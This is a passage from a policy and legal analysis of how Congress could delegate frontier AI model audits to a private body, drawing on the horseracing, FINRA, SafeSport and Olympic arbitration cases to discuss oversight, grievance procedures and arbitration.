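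An AI bill could easily repeat this mistake by requiring the Commerce Department and the recognised body to agree on each standard, with an arbitrator to break ties. No public official would then have the final say.

Courts applying these cases ask whether the private body is subordinate to a public agency. The agency must oversee what the body does and be able to approve, reject or change it.

### The horseracing litigation

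Courts have recently applied this test most thoroughly to the horseracing law. As first written, the law let the FTC reject a rule that conflicted with the statute, but not one that was bad policy. When people objected to the horseracing authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to second-guess those rules. In November 2022, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the law unconstitutional because the FTC lacked that power.

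Congress amended the law within weeks to let the FTC rewrite the authority's rules. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023. The Fifth Circuit agreed in July 2024 that the amendment had fixed the rulemaking problem, but struck down the authority's enforcement powers, which it had not considered before. Two months later, the Eighth Circuit sided with the Sixth, though one judge dissented in part. The Supreme Court then put the Fifth Circuit's ruling on hold, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association*.

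The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes phone companies pay into a fund for affordable service and bases the charges on a private company's financial projections. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections, and the company makes no policy. Three days later the Court vacated all three horseracing decisions and told the appeals courts to reconsider them.

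The Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in December 2025. On 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement powers again. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) wrote that the authority could investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, levy fines and seek injunctions without the FTC's permission.

The two courts use the same test but disagree about how to apply it, including when the FTC's review must come. The Sixth Circuit was satisfied that the FTC can review a penalty afresh, but Judge Duncan thought this review came far too late. He described a veterinarian who still had two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer, and the authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. Even if the FTC had reversed the penalty, the search would already have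 happened.

The courts also disagree about whether the FTC could give itself more control over the authority's enforcement. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the FTC could write a rule requiring the authority to get permission before it searches or sues. Judge Duncan replied that Congress had given the authority the power to search and sue, and that an agency can't rewrite a statute.

The Fifth Circuit's argument is strongest on lawsuits, because the statute gives the FTC no role before or after the authority sues. It is weaker on fines, which the FTC can cancel. *The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2025), a law review comment on the court's earlier ruling, argues that the reasoning is flawed and could have disastrous consequences well beyond horseracing.

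Congress could avoid the dispute by writing the agency's controls into an AI statute instead of leaving the agency to create them later. Most of these controls appear in Judge Duncan's comparison of the horseracing authority with FINRA. The SEC can investigate and sue by itself, issue subpoenas, revoke FINRA's registration and remove its directors for cause, while the FTC has none of these powers over the horseracing authority. But Judge Duncan did not decide whether FINRA's arrangement is constitutional, so copying it would not guarantee that the AI statute would be upheld.

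The Fifth Circuit rejected a due process claim because the law bars industry officials, people with a financial interest in racehorses, and their close relatives from the horseracing authority's board. An AI law would need a similar rule to prevent one developer's employees from voting on a competitor's model.

On 15 May 2026, Oklahoma and other challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear the Sixth Circuit case, according to the docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The latest confirmed step is the federal government's response on 28 August, *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), which describes the authority as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC. Anyone drafting an AI bill should check what the Court has done since.

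The law has stayed in force in most of the country. The Fifth Circuit put its own June ruling on hold, and the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by July, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026). Louisiana is exempt because of a separate injunction, and Texas racetracks cannot broadcast their races to other states, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*. By June the authority had listed more than 3,300 enforcement rulings, all made under powers that one appeals court considers unlawful.

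If the Supreme Court agreed with the Fifth Circuit, horseracing could have valid rules that nobody is clearly authorised to enforce, because the statute does not assign enforcement to the FTC. An AI bill could prevent this with a fallback clause that transfers any power a court takes from the private body to the supervising agency.

### Expulsion from FINRA

The SEC's extensive powers did not fully protect FINRA from a similar challenge. FINRA had begun an expedited process to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage it accused of violating an earlier order. Because most brokerages need FINRA membership to trade, Alpine argued that expulsion could destroy the firm before the SEC reviewed the case.

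In November 2024, the D.C. Circuit held that Alpine would probably win on this point. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. It let FINRA continue the hearing, because Alpine had not shown that the hearing itself would cause irreparable harm. This was a preliminary ruling, so the court did not finally decide whether FINRA's powers are constitutional.

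Stopping one release is milder than expelling a company from its industry, since the developer could still sell its older models. But a start-up with a single product might not survive a long delay. A delay of a few months could cost even a large developer billions of dollars in sales and let competitors catch up. A court could therefore extend the reasoning in *Alpine* to a blocked release, though it wouldn't have to.

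### Whether the body is really private

Congress could avoid the private nondelegation doctrine by making the auditor part of the government, but then other constitutional rules would apply, including those on who appoints and removes officials.

The main test for whether a body is private comes from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), in which an artist sued Amtrak for refusing to display his political billboard. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak had to respect the First Amendment because Congress had created it by special law for public purposes and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

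Judge Duncan applied the same test to the horseracing authority and concluded that it is private. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the law, and it chooses its own directors. An existing non-profit that Congress recognised for AI audits would probably be private too. A corporation would probably count as government if Congress created it and had the Commerce Secretary choose most of the board.

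The accounting board, the PCAOB, counts as part of the government. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the president had too little control over the board, because the SEC could remove its members only for good cause and the Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court struck down the members' protection from removal and left the rest of the board's structure in place. It also upheld their appointment by the SEC, because the SEC supervises them closely enough to make them lower-ranking officers, whom a department head may appoint.

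The president has since gained more control over the agencies themselves. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled against laws that protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. If such an agency supervised the AI body, the agency's leaders would therefore answer to the president, which makes public control easier to establish. But a president could also dismiss officials who refused to pressure the auditors to pass a favoured company's model. Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, also asks whether agencies that Congress meant to be independent can lawfully continue without that independence. A bill could avoid this uncertainty by making an ordinary department, such as Commerce, the supervisor.

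Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that courts should look at a body's power instead of its legal form. On this view, the horseracing authority's directors are federal officers because they make binding rules, so the president, a court or a department head should have appointed them. Judge Duncan thought *Lebron* prevented him from accepting a similar argument, and added that the private nondelegation doctrine already stops Congress from giving unsupervised power to private directors. If the Supreme Court adopted Cato's view, the directors of a private AI body with binding powers would need public appointments.

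A private body can also be a state actor, meaning that courts treat some of its conduct as the government's and hold that conduct to constitutional limits. Government recognition alone does not make a body a state actor. In 1987, the Supreme Court held that the US Olympic Committee was not one, despite its federal charter and its exclusive rights to the word "Olympic". Most courts have reached the same conclusion about FINRA, so a broker who refuses to answer its questions usually can't rely on the constitutional right against self-incrimination.

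Closer government involvement can make a private body a state actor, which the Constitution binds as it binds the government. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that a school sports association in Tennessee was a state actor, largely because public school officials ran it. If an agency told an AI audit body to search a developer's offices, a court would be more likely to apply the constitutional limits on searches. The agency control that makes a delegation lawful could therefore also subject the body to more constitutional rules. That tradeoff is reasonable, since a body that can search offices should have to respect those limits.

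Private status doesn't necessarily exempt the body from administrative law either. According to FBT Gibbons, a federal court in Kentucky ruled in April 2026 that the horseracing authority's fee formula, which weighted charges by prize money, was arbitrary. The authority has since switched to charging per start. A developer that thought its share of an AI levy was too large could try arguing that the levy's formula was arbitrary too.

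### A ladder of powers

The more a private body can do to an unwilling developer, the more control a government agency needs over it. The cases do not give an exact rule for AI, but they suggest roughly how much control would be legally safe for each of five increasingly coercive powers.

#### Advisory tests

The body could test models and publish advice without agency control. The developer could release its model on day 30 despite the failed test. An agency could also ask the body for advice, as long as the agency made the decision.

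The body's advisory role is harder to defend if other rules attach automatic consequences to its advice. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court noted that the private company's projections had no legal or practical effect until the FCC adopted them. If every federal department had to stop buying a model that failed the body's test, the test would be more than advice, and a court might expect an official to have approved the result.

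#### Binding standards

All three appeals courts in the horseracing litigation have accepted privately written rules if the agency can change them on policy grounds. For the cyber test, the agency would need the power to decide that the requirement is too strict, or that testers must leave on any filter the released product will include.

It should also approve the main testing conditions, since auditors make a policy choice when they turn off a filter that the standard doesn't mention.

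It is less clear whether a rule may take effect before the agency approves it. Some FINRA rules do, but Judge Duncan accepted the horseracing rules partly because the FTC has the final say before they take effect. An AI agency could reduce the legal risk by approving some kinds of changes in advance, such as replacing a leaked test with another of similar difficulty.

#### Compelled access

Suppose the body wants the developer's records to check whether the product will include the filter, and the developer refuses. The Fifth Circuit would probably require the agency to issue the demand or approve it first. The Sixth Circuit would probably allow the body to issue the demand itself if the agency could limit such demands by rule.

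FINRA gets information from brokers without subpoenas. Brokers agree to provide it as a condition of membership, and FINRA can discipline those that refuse. An AI law could use the same method, but consent means less when a company needs membership to stay in business. People in horseracing also had to agree to searches and subpoenas, and Judge Duncan treated that requirement as an injury that gave them standing to sue.

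The safest approach would be for the agency to issue an access order when a developer submits a model. The order could list the systems and records the auditors may examine. If the auditors had to wait for permission halfway through a 30-day review, they could lose much of the time they need for testing.

#### Fines and other penalties

If the body fined the developer for misdescribing its product, the agency should be able to review the evidence afresh, and the developer shouldn't have to pay before that review ends. The electricity law is close to this model because it delays penalties and lets FERC review them, but the horseracing law doesn't delay them automatically.

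The Fifth Circuit would probably also want an official to be able to stop a case before it reaches a penalty. Settlements are another gap in agency oversight. Judge Duncan described a woman whom the horseracing authority fined $55,000 and barred from racing for four years. She settled with the authority while her case was before the FTC, which then dismissed it. An AI law could close this gap by requiring the agency to approve settlements.

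People accused of doping violations have also argued that they are entitled to a jury. Courts have let several of their cases proceed, so courts could still limit a private body's power to fine even if the agency reviewed every penalty.

#### Blocking a release

A block that took effect on day 24 and left the developer to appeal would be vulnerable to legal challenge under the reasoning in *Alpine*. An agency official should adopt, change or reject the finding before a block takes effect. The official would have only six days before the planned launch, which might not be long enough to repeat the test with the filter on.

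Congress could provide more time by setting a waiting period for every covered model. For example, it could forbid release until 45 days after submission, whatever the auditors found. The official would then have three weeks to examine the failed test. Because Congress would impose the delay on all covered models, the private body would not be deciding who had to wait.

US merger law works similarly. Companies planning a large merger generally have to notify the government and wait 30 days, and officials who still object have to go to court. A waiting period for AI models would delay safe ones too, although the agency could end it early if a model clearly passed.

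### Control and speed

The controls in this ladder would also take time. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the supervision needed to make the delegation constitutional undermines the reason for using a private body. Tight supervision adds the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid, but a loosely supervised body exercises public power without enough public accountability.

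Frazier supports this with the history of stockbroking. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas compared the government to someone who keeps a loaded shotgun behind the door but hopes never to use it. Self-regulation later proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress expanded the SEC's authority, so that many more of the private bodies' rules and penalties needed its approval or review. Frazier accepts that some of this expansion was justified, but expects government oversight of an AI body with broad powers to grow in the same way.

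His plan for specialised bodies would leave the most coercive decisions to agencies. He would also have Congress set fixed deadlines for agency review. Deadlines would help, but the law would have to specify what happens when an agency misses one.

One option is to treat the private finding as approved if the agency does nothing. *Consumers' Research* offers some support for this. Under an FCC rule, the private company's projections count as approved if the FCC takes no action for 14 days, and the Court upheld the scheme. But the Court stressed that the company was only doing arithmetic. Deciding whether a model has failed a cyber test takes judgement, so a court could easily object if a private finding blocked a model because an official didn't have time to respond.

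The other option is to let the developer release the model. That is much safer legally, but it fails when the agency is overloaded, which is Khan's objection to OpenAI's proposal. A better rule would extend the waiting period once, by a fixed number of days, and then allow the release. The agency would still need enough experts to use the extra time. An office with $10 million a year might sign whatever the private body recommended. That would be poor supervision, but it might survive in court, since judges have mostly asked whether an agency can overrule a private body and much less about how often it does.

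The slowest procedures would apply to proposed blocks, which would be the rarest decisions. There are so few frontier developers that the agency might have to consider only a few blocks a year. Three weeks for each would be expensive for the developer but manageable for the agency. Frequent changes to the tests are a harder problem. Frazier says technical standards can be updated continuously, but the horseracing decisions suggest that this is true only of non-binding standards.

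The agency could keep most of the speed by adopting the general requirement that a model must not be able to break into a company network without human help, and treating the private body's tests as evidence of whether a model meets it. The body could revise its methods whenever it liked, because no result would bind a developer until an official acted on it. Developers would have less certainty, since an official could disagree with a test their model had passed. For catastrophic risks, that drawback seems acceptable if it lets the tests keep up with the technology.

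Frazier also wants Congress to decide in advance whether a developer may release a model under temporary safeguards during an appeal. In the disputed case, the agency could let a few customers use the model with the filter on. That wouldn't work for an openly released model, because anyone who had downloaded it could remove the filter, and the developer couldn't take the model back.

### Anthropic's draft bill

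Anthropic's draft bill avoids most of the delegation problem, because outside evaluators could only report a danger and the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt the model. According to Baker Botts, the draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, so a developer would not face different tests from several agencies.

The developer in the example could probably release its model on day 30 under this draft. A break-in on a simulated network shows a dangerous ability, but is unlikely to prove by itself that the model posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale the draft requires. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents that leading laboratories recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft's test concerns future risk, so a smaller incident could still count as evidence, but Commerce would need a strong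 case.

That high threshold is a policy choice that the private nondelegation doctrine does not require. Congress could keep the public decision-maker and let Commerce act on a smaller or less immediate danger. Congress also doesn't have to make Commerce wait for a judge's decision. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can ground an aircraft by its own order.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a draft in September that would let the government block certain models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. They had not settled how much power the government would have.

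The main difference is that, during a court dispute, Anthropic's draft would let the model stay on the market until a judge halted it, while the Senate approach would presumably keep it off the market unless a judge let it back on. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power is closer to the Senate approach. Both approaches could use a private auditor's evidence without giving the auditor the final decision. For a severe danger, the Senate approach is better, because even a few days on the market could give an attacker time to use the model or thousands of people time to download it.

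### The European rule

EU law has a comparable limit, set by *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). An Italian steel company objected to charges from a scrap-metal scheme that a European public authority had handed to two private bodies. The Court of Justice ruled that the authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, subject to strict supervision, but not broad discretion over policy. The court relaxed the rule somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets agency restrict short selling in emergencies, but that agency is a public body and the law closely defined its powers. A private auditor in the EU could therefore probably measure how often a model breaks into a network, but a public institution would have to set the acceptable limit.

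## Grievance procedures: who may complain, about what, and how fast

A grievance is a complaint to the private body about its own conduct or how it reached a decision. The developer of the model that failed on day 24 thinks the test was badly run because the auditors switched off the filter. It will want the body to correct this before a public official decides whether to keep the model off the market.

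An appeal is a request for a different result and need not allege misconduct. The developer could accept that the auditors ran the test properly and still argue that four break-ins in a hundred attempts should count as a pass. A whistleblower report comes from an insider who believes somebody is breaking the rules or hiding a danger, such as an engineer who knows her company gave the auditors a weaker model than the one it plans to sell. An incident report is a notice that something has gone wrong, often filed by the company itself because a law requires it.

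The body should sort complaints as they arrive, because a report of an escaped model can't wait for a hearing. The complaint about the filter is both a grievance and grounds for an appeal, so one proceeding should settle both. Otherwise, one office could apologize to the developer while another upheld the failing result.

### How complaints work in Olympic sport

An Olympic governing body must offer an athlete a hearing before excluding her, because winning her case after the race usually does her little good. An AI body could likewise send the developer a draft finding and hear its objections before recording a failure. A draft sent on day 20 would have revealed the missing filter four days earlier.

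A complaint against the governing body itself follows a different procedure. Under the U.S. Code's *Complaints against national governing bodies*, the complainant can argue only that the body is failing to meet its statutory duties. The US Olympic and Paralympic Committee's guide, *Section 10 Complaints*, describes the steps. The complainant pays a fee, and the Committee's dispute resolution unit checks the paperwork. The Committee's chair then appoints a panel of three volunteers: a member of the Committee's board, a representative of the governing bodies and a representative of the athletes. The governing body can ask the panel to dismiss the complaint. If that fails, the panel holds a hearing and recommends a result. The Committee's full board then decides, and the loser can go to arbitration.

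The statute's 90-day limit covers only the time until the hearing, so the board's decision and any arbitration take additional time. The process also has a weakness that an AI body should avoid. A lawyer from the dispute resolution unit advises the panel and the unit drafts the panel's decision, but if the case goes to arbitration, a lawyer from the same unit may represent the Committee.

Until 2020, complainants also had to exhaust the governing body's own remedies before they could go to the Committee. The U.S. Code's *Ted Stevens Olympic and Amateur Sports Act*, in its 2019 text, excused only those who could show by "clear and convincing evidence" that exhausting those remedies would cause unnecessary delay. The Committee had 30 days to decide whether a complainant had met this requirement. Congress deleted the requirement in the law it passed after the gymnastics abuse scandal.

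Requiring complainants to exhaust internal remedies first lets a body correct simple mistakes with little effort and gives any later tribunal a record of the facts. But it also lets the accused body control the pace. If an AI law copied the old Olympic rule, a ruling on whether the developer had exhausted its remedies could take as long as Hassabis's 30-day review. A better rule would require developers to use the internal process first, but treat it as exhausted once the body missed a short deadline. Anyone reporting an imminent danger should be able to go straight to the supervising agency.

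Courts mostly stay out of Olympic disputes but will hear a claim that a sports body broke its own rules, according to Koller's *Amateur Regulation and the Unmoored United States Olympic and Paralympic Committee* (2019). In 1994, for example, a federal judge stopped the US Figure Skating Association from holding Tonya Harding's disciplinary hearing on the date it had chosen, because it was too soon for her to prepare adequately. A later order vacated the ruling on other grounds.

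In the 21 days before the Games, the Olympic law bars courts from granting an injunction against the Committee in a dispute over an athlete's place if the Committee swears that its own process can't finish in time. The rule prevents last-minute changes to teams, but an athlete with a good case can lose her place because the process is slow. A similar rule for AI launches would reward the audit body for delay.

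The Committee must pay for an ombudsman who gives athletes free, independent advice and helps mediate disputes. In *Passing the Torch* (2024), the Commission on the State of U.S. Olympics and Paralympics, which Congress set up in 2020, recommended abolishing the post once athletes had a fully independent organisation of their own, so that they would know where to turn. A frontier developer has its own lawyers, but a junior auditor or a member of the public might need free advice.

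### FINRA's hearings and internal appeals

When FINRA accuses a broker or firm of breaking a rule, its enforcement staff file a disciplinary complaint, and a hearing officer whom FINRA employs usually hears the case with two people from the industry. Either side can appeal within 25 days to the National Adjudicatory Council, an internal committee made up mostly of people from outside the industry. The council can raise a penalty as well as lower it, which discourages weak appeals. A firm that loses there has 30 days to apply to the SEC, which can reduce or cancel the penalty but not increase it.

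An appeal to the council generally suspends the penalty. When Alpine Securities sued, the rules also suspended fines, but not expulsions, on an application to the SEC. The D.C. Circuit closed that gap in Alpine's case.

Contested cases often take years to go through every stage, which may be acceptable for a fine but not for a model launch. But when FINRA staff ask for a temporary order to stop serious harm to investors, the hearing generally takes place within 15 days.

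An AI body couldn't easily copy FINRA's panels. FINRA can choose from thousands of firms, so it can usually find panellists who don't compete directly with the accused. There are about five frontier developers, so any panellist still working in the industry would be employed by the accused developer or a competitor. Academics, retired engineers and staff from the National Labs would be safer choices.

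### SafeSport's record

In 2017 Congress designated the US Center for SafeSport, a private non-profit, to investigate abuse in Olympic sport. Most of its cases concern coaches and other individuals, so they resemble whistleblower reports more than grievances. But its record is good evidence of what happens when a recognised body receives far more complaints than expected.

The U.S. Center for SafeSport received 9,683 reports in 2025, about 186 a week, up from 3,708 in 2021, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Its dedicated funding stayed at $20 million a year over that period, while inflation cut that money's buying power by 24 per cent. The annual report also gives the outcomes of every case up to the end of 2025.

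| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No jurisdiction | 6,830 | 21% |
| Jurisdiction declined | 10,213 | 32% |
| Jurisdictional hold | 1,329 | 4% |
| Administrative hold | 6,644 | 21% |
| Administrative closure | 3,438 | 11% |
| Violation | 3,322 | 10% |
| No violation | 259 | 1% |

Only about one case in nine ended with a finding on whether the accused person had broken the rules. That figure is a bit unfair to the Center, because more than half the cases were outside its jurisdiction or were ones it chose not to take. It can refer such cases to the sport's governing body. Excluding the three jurisdictional categories leaves 13,663 cases, of which 74 per cent ended in an administrative hold or closure. In 1,944 of those, the Center still issued an admonishment or a letter of concern, and in 3,586 the alleged victim declined to take part or stopped responding.

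The commission concluded in 2024 that SafeSport had lost athletes' trust because of its growing backlog, long delays and heavy use of administrative closures. In the first quarter of 2022 SafeSport had 907 open cases, more than a quarter of them over a year old. Athletes who had dealt with SafeSport directly rated their satisfaction with it at 3.7 out of ten on average. Among everyone who had been through its resolution process, 48 per cent said the process was rarely or never timely.

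Some closures also prevented anyone else from acting. In June 2023 the Center told a governing body that it was taking over a case of alleged sexual bullying and, in the next sentence, that it was closing the case. Because the Center had exclusive jurisdiction, the governing body could not pursue the case itself. An AI law could avoid this by requiring the audit body to send the supervising agency the complaint and evidence from any case it closes without a finding.

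The commission wanted Congress to fund SafeSport directly and pay for more investigators. It also wanted to stop charging governing bodies more when SafeSport handled more of their cases, since this gave them a reason to discourage complaints. It would forbid SafeSport to close a case merely because the victim did not want to take part. It did not want to scrap SafeSport, which 70 per cent of the elite athletes the commission surveyed thought at least somewhat effective.

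SafeSport replies that it has become faster since it changed its procedures in April 2024. In the two years after the change, the average time to an outcome was 27.5 days, down from 37 in the two years before, even though the number of cases rose by 30 per cent. Cases that went through most of the process took 141 days on average, down from 155. The number of cases open for more than two years fell from 103 in January 2024 to 26 in January 2026 and eight by June 2026, according to a statement from the U.S. Center for SafeSport (2026).

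These averages understate how long the Center takes, because they include only cases it opened and closed within the same two-year period. The comparison is still reasonably fair, since the same limit applies to both periods. The fall in very old cases is also impressive, so the commission's complaint about delay is partly out of date.

Benita Fitzgerald Mosley, SafeSport's chief executive since February 2026, was a member of the commission that wanted to restrict closures. Asked about closures in June, she said that the Center needs evidence beyond an initial report and has no subpoena power to make people take part, according to *The Calling*, a post on The SafeSport Illusion, a blog critical of the Center. That is a fair answer when the victim is the only witness, but a weaker one when there are others to interview, which was the commission's point.

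An AI audit body would have an advantage here because much of the evidence about a test is in computer logs. If an engineer reported a swapped model and then went silent for fear of losing her job, auditors with an access order could still check which model they had received.

### Who should be able to complain about an AI audit

Standing is the right to have a complaint heard. The Olympic rule gives standing to members and people eligible to join. The same rule in an AI law would exclude nearly everyone a dangerous model could hurt.

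The audited developer has the strongest claim to a right to complain, since it knows its own product and loses the most from a mistake. The main objection is that a developer with a hundred lawyers could dispute everything, tying up the body's few cyber specialists in hearings when they should be testing other models. The law could limit each expedited grievance to one or two specific errors and make the developer pay the costs of a frivolous complaint.

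Unlike most outsiders, a rival developer has both the expertise to notice when the body is too lenient with a competitor and a commercial reason to report it. It also has a commercial reason to use complaints to delay the competitor's launch or learn its secrets. Rivals should probably be able to complain that the body applied a standard inconsistently, but without being able to see the competitor's evidence or stop its release.

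An engineer may know from the start about deliberate concealment that a short audit can't reliably detect. She isn't a party to the audit, and she shouldn't have to argue a case against her employer to report a danger. She needs a confidential channel and protection from retaliation more than a hearing. If her information is credible, the body should have to reopen the finding. The body's own employees need the same protection, and they should report to the supervising agency instead of their managers.

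Another auditor might repeat the test and get a different result. That auditor would understand the dispute better than almost anyone, but it might also want to take over the first auditor's work. Giving it standing to litigate seems unnecessary, because the body could require every audit team to record its disagreements and send them to the agency.

The hardest question is whether members of the public may complain. They bear much of the risk, and if Congress bars private suits under the statute, a grievance may be their only way to challenge a careless audit. But SafeSport struggled with complaints from a population of about 13 million. The leading chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom would complain about things unrelated to audits, such as rude answers or price rises, and anyone can now use AI to write complaints in bulk.

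An ombudsman with full standing before the body could accept complaints from anyone, look for patterns, and bring the serious ones to the body. If an attacker broke into a hospital's network with a model's help, the hospital could then get the model's audit examined without having to prove how the auditors went wrong. The supervising agency should pay the ombudsman, since someone paid by the body would find it awkward to criticise it.

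### Evidence the complainant cannot see

Because the tests would be secret and some of the evidence classified, a developer might have to contest a failure without knowing what its model did.

The body can avoid much of this problem by disclosing the test's settings but not its contents. It can tell the developer which model version it tested, how many attempts it allowed and which filters were on, without revealing how the simulated network worked. The settings are enough to resolve the dispute about the filter.

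If the developer claimed that the simulated network was unrealistically easy to attack, it would need to know more about the test. Britain partly solves this problem in national security cases by letting a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party. But after seeing it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that party, who may be the only one able to explain the evidence. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. The same approach would be sensible here, although a company facing a delayed launch has less at stake than a person facing restrictions on his liberty. The body could also retire the disputed test, show it to the developer, and write a replacement. That would be the fairest option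 but also the most expensive, so the body could not do it often.

Rivals and members of the public should not get any secret evidence. An ombudsman with a security clearance could examine it for them and report whether the complaint has merit.

### Ten days or ninety

Suppose the developer files its grievance on day 24, as soon as it learns that the model has failed. A 10-day expedited review would end on day 34, four days after the planned launch, and a 90-day review would end on day 114, twelve weeks after it.

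Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that models stayed at the top of its capability index for a median of about seven weeks. If the developer's model would have been the best in the world on day 30, it would probably have lost that position before a 90-day review ended, so the developer could win the grievance and still miss its most valuable sales period. Most models never lead the index, and a model can earn money long after it loses the lead. For those models, a 90-day delay would be less damaging, though still expensive.

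Ten days is enough to resolve the dispute about the filter. By day 27, the body could disclose the test settings and appoint reviewers who had no part in the original audit. From day 28 to day 31, the reviewers could repeat the test with the filter on. They could then give both sides two days to comment and decide on day 34. This tight schedule would fail if the body had no spare specialists or computing power. The body could avoid most such disputes by agreeing on the product's settings with the developer on day 1.

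Ten days is too short to resolve a claim that an auditor secretly worked for a competitor, or that the standard itself is unreasonable. Such claims need interviews, documents and sometimes public comment, so 90 days would be a better limit. The expedited procedure should be limited to complaints that could change the result for a model awaiting release and that depend on a narrow question of fact. Developers will claim that every complaint is urgent, so someone else has to decide which ones qualify, preferably within a day.

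### Release while a grievance is pending

If filing a grievance automatically suspended the effect of a failed test, every developer that failed would have reason to file one. With a 90-day review, the model could be on sale for twelve weeks before the body ruled, which is longer than a model typically stays at the top of Epoch's index. A developer that lost its case would already have made most of its money from the lead.

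If the finding stayed in force however long the review took, the body would have little reason to hurry. The 45-day wait for an official to review a finding would also solve most of this problem. No covered model could go on sale before day 45 anyway, so a grievance that ended on day 34 would not delay the sale and would leave the official 11 days to consider the result. If the body missed its deadline, the official would decide on the evidence available and could count the body's failure to answer the complaint in the developer's favour.

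If a grievance takes longer, the official could allow a limited release with the filter on in the meantime, unless the developer plans to release the model openly.

Complaints that a model wrongly passed need the opposite default. The launch should go ahead unless the complaint comes with evidence that the agency finds credible, such as logs showing that the company gave the auditors a different model. Otherwise, rivals would file complaints to delay every important release. If the evidence is credible, the agency could extend the waiting period once, for long enough to repeat the test on the right model.

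## Mandatory arbitration: which disputes it can settle

If the body's internal review upheld the developer's failing result on the cyber test, mandatory arbitration would let the developer put its case to a private tribunal outside the body, and the tribunal's decision would bind both sides. But if a statute sent every dispute to arbitration, private tribunals would decide some that they should not.

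### Who is arguing, and over what

When a developer disputes a test, it is easy to get both sides' consent to arbitration. The body can agree to arbitrate as a condition of recognition, as Olympic governing bodies do, and the developer consents by demanding arbitration. The developer usually wants a corrected finding, and three experts can decide questions such as whether auditors switched off the wrong filter at least as well as a judge could, and probably faster. The main danger is that the people a dangerous model could hurt are not represented at the hearing. The developer and the body might agree to a settlement that suits them both but leaves others at risk, so the supervising agency should have to approve any settlement.

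If two organisations compete to be the recognised body, the law can reasonably make them accept arbitration when they apply, because they are seeking a public role. Arbitrators could check whether the contest followed its own rules, but the agency should choose the winner. That choice is a public policy decision, because the winner gets power over every developer and a bad choice would harm many people besides the loser.

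A hospital whose network was attacked with a model's help would seek damages from the developer, probably under state negligence law. A court can order the developer to hand over internal records, and its published ruling guides later cases. Arbitration usually provides less access to records and less guidance for later cases. If the hospital was a customer, its contract may already require arbitration, but that does not justify an audit statute imposing arbitration on victims who never agreed to it.

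### How Olympic arbitration works

Certification requires a governing body to arbitrate when it keeps an athlete, coach, trainer, manager, administrator or official out of a competition.

Under section 220529, disputes over a governing body's own status reach arbitration only after the US Olympic and Paralympic Committee (USOPC) has ruled on them. The law used to send these cases to the American Arbitration Association, but since 2020 it has let the USOPC designate the provider. According to the USOPC, New Era ADR took over new cases on 31 July 2023, with the agreement of the councils that represent athletes and governing bodies. That agreement is important because the arbitrators review the USOPC's own decisions, and an AI audit body should likewise not be able to choose alone the arbitrators who review its decisions.

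Under the U.S. Code, the arbitrators decide by majority unless the parties require unanimity. They don't have to follow courtroom rules of evidence, and they can demand any further evidence they consider necessary. Their award is binding if it is "not inconsistent with the constitution and bylaws" of the Committee. The Committee writes those documents and its decision is the one under review, so an AI law should require the award to be consistent with the statute instead.

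Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award for serious defects, such as corruption, obvious bias, a refusal to hear important evidence, or a decision outside the arbitrators' powers. It normally can't do so just because the arbitrators were wrong.

These limits can cause trouble when a dispute affects someone who is not taking part. In 2000 two American wrestlers, Matt Lindland and Keith Sieracki, each won an arbitration over the same place on the Olympic team. Lindland's arbitrator ordered a rematch, which Lindland won. Sieracki then went to a different arbitrator, who restored the original result in Sieracki's favour. A federal appeals court enforced Lindland's award. Two panels could similarly disagree about the same cyber test, so that a flaw in it excused one developer's model but not a competitor's. A bill could avoid this by having one panel hear all challenges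 to a given test.

### The college rugby lawsuit

National Collegiate Rugby (NCR) organises competitions for more than 630 American colleges, and USA Rugby is the sport's certified governing body. NCR accused USA Rugby of calling its events "unsanctioned", threatening referees who worked at them, and demanding a $60,000 fee for its main championship. NCR sued in Texas under the Olympic law and under state laws on defamation, fraud, deceptive trade practices and interference with contracts. USA Rugby asked the court to order arbitration.

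In *National Collegiate Rugby Inc. v. McGregor* (2025), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, who makes recommendations to the trial judge, considered the substance of these claims rather than their labels. He found that all the state-law claims depended on whether USA Rugby had overstepped its authority under the Olympic law, and that the Olympic law therefore displaced them. Courts have treated federal claims differently, for example by letting people sue sports bodies for race discrimination despite the Olympic procedures.

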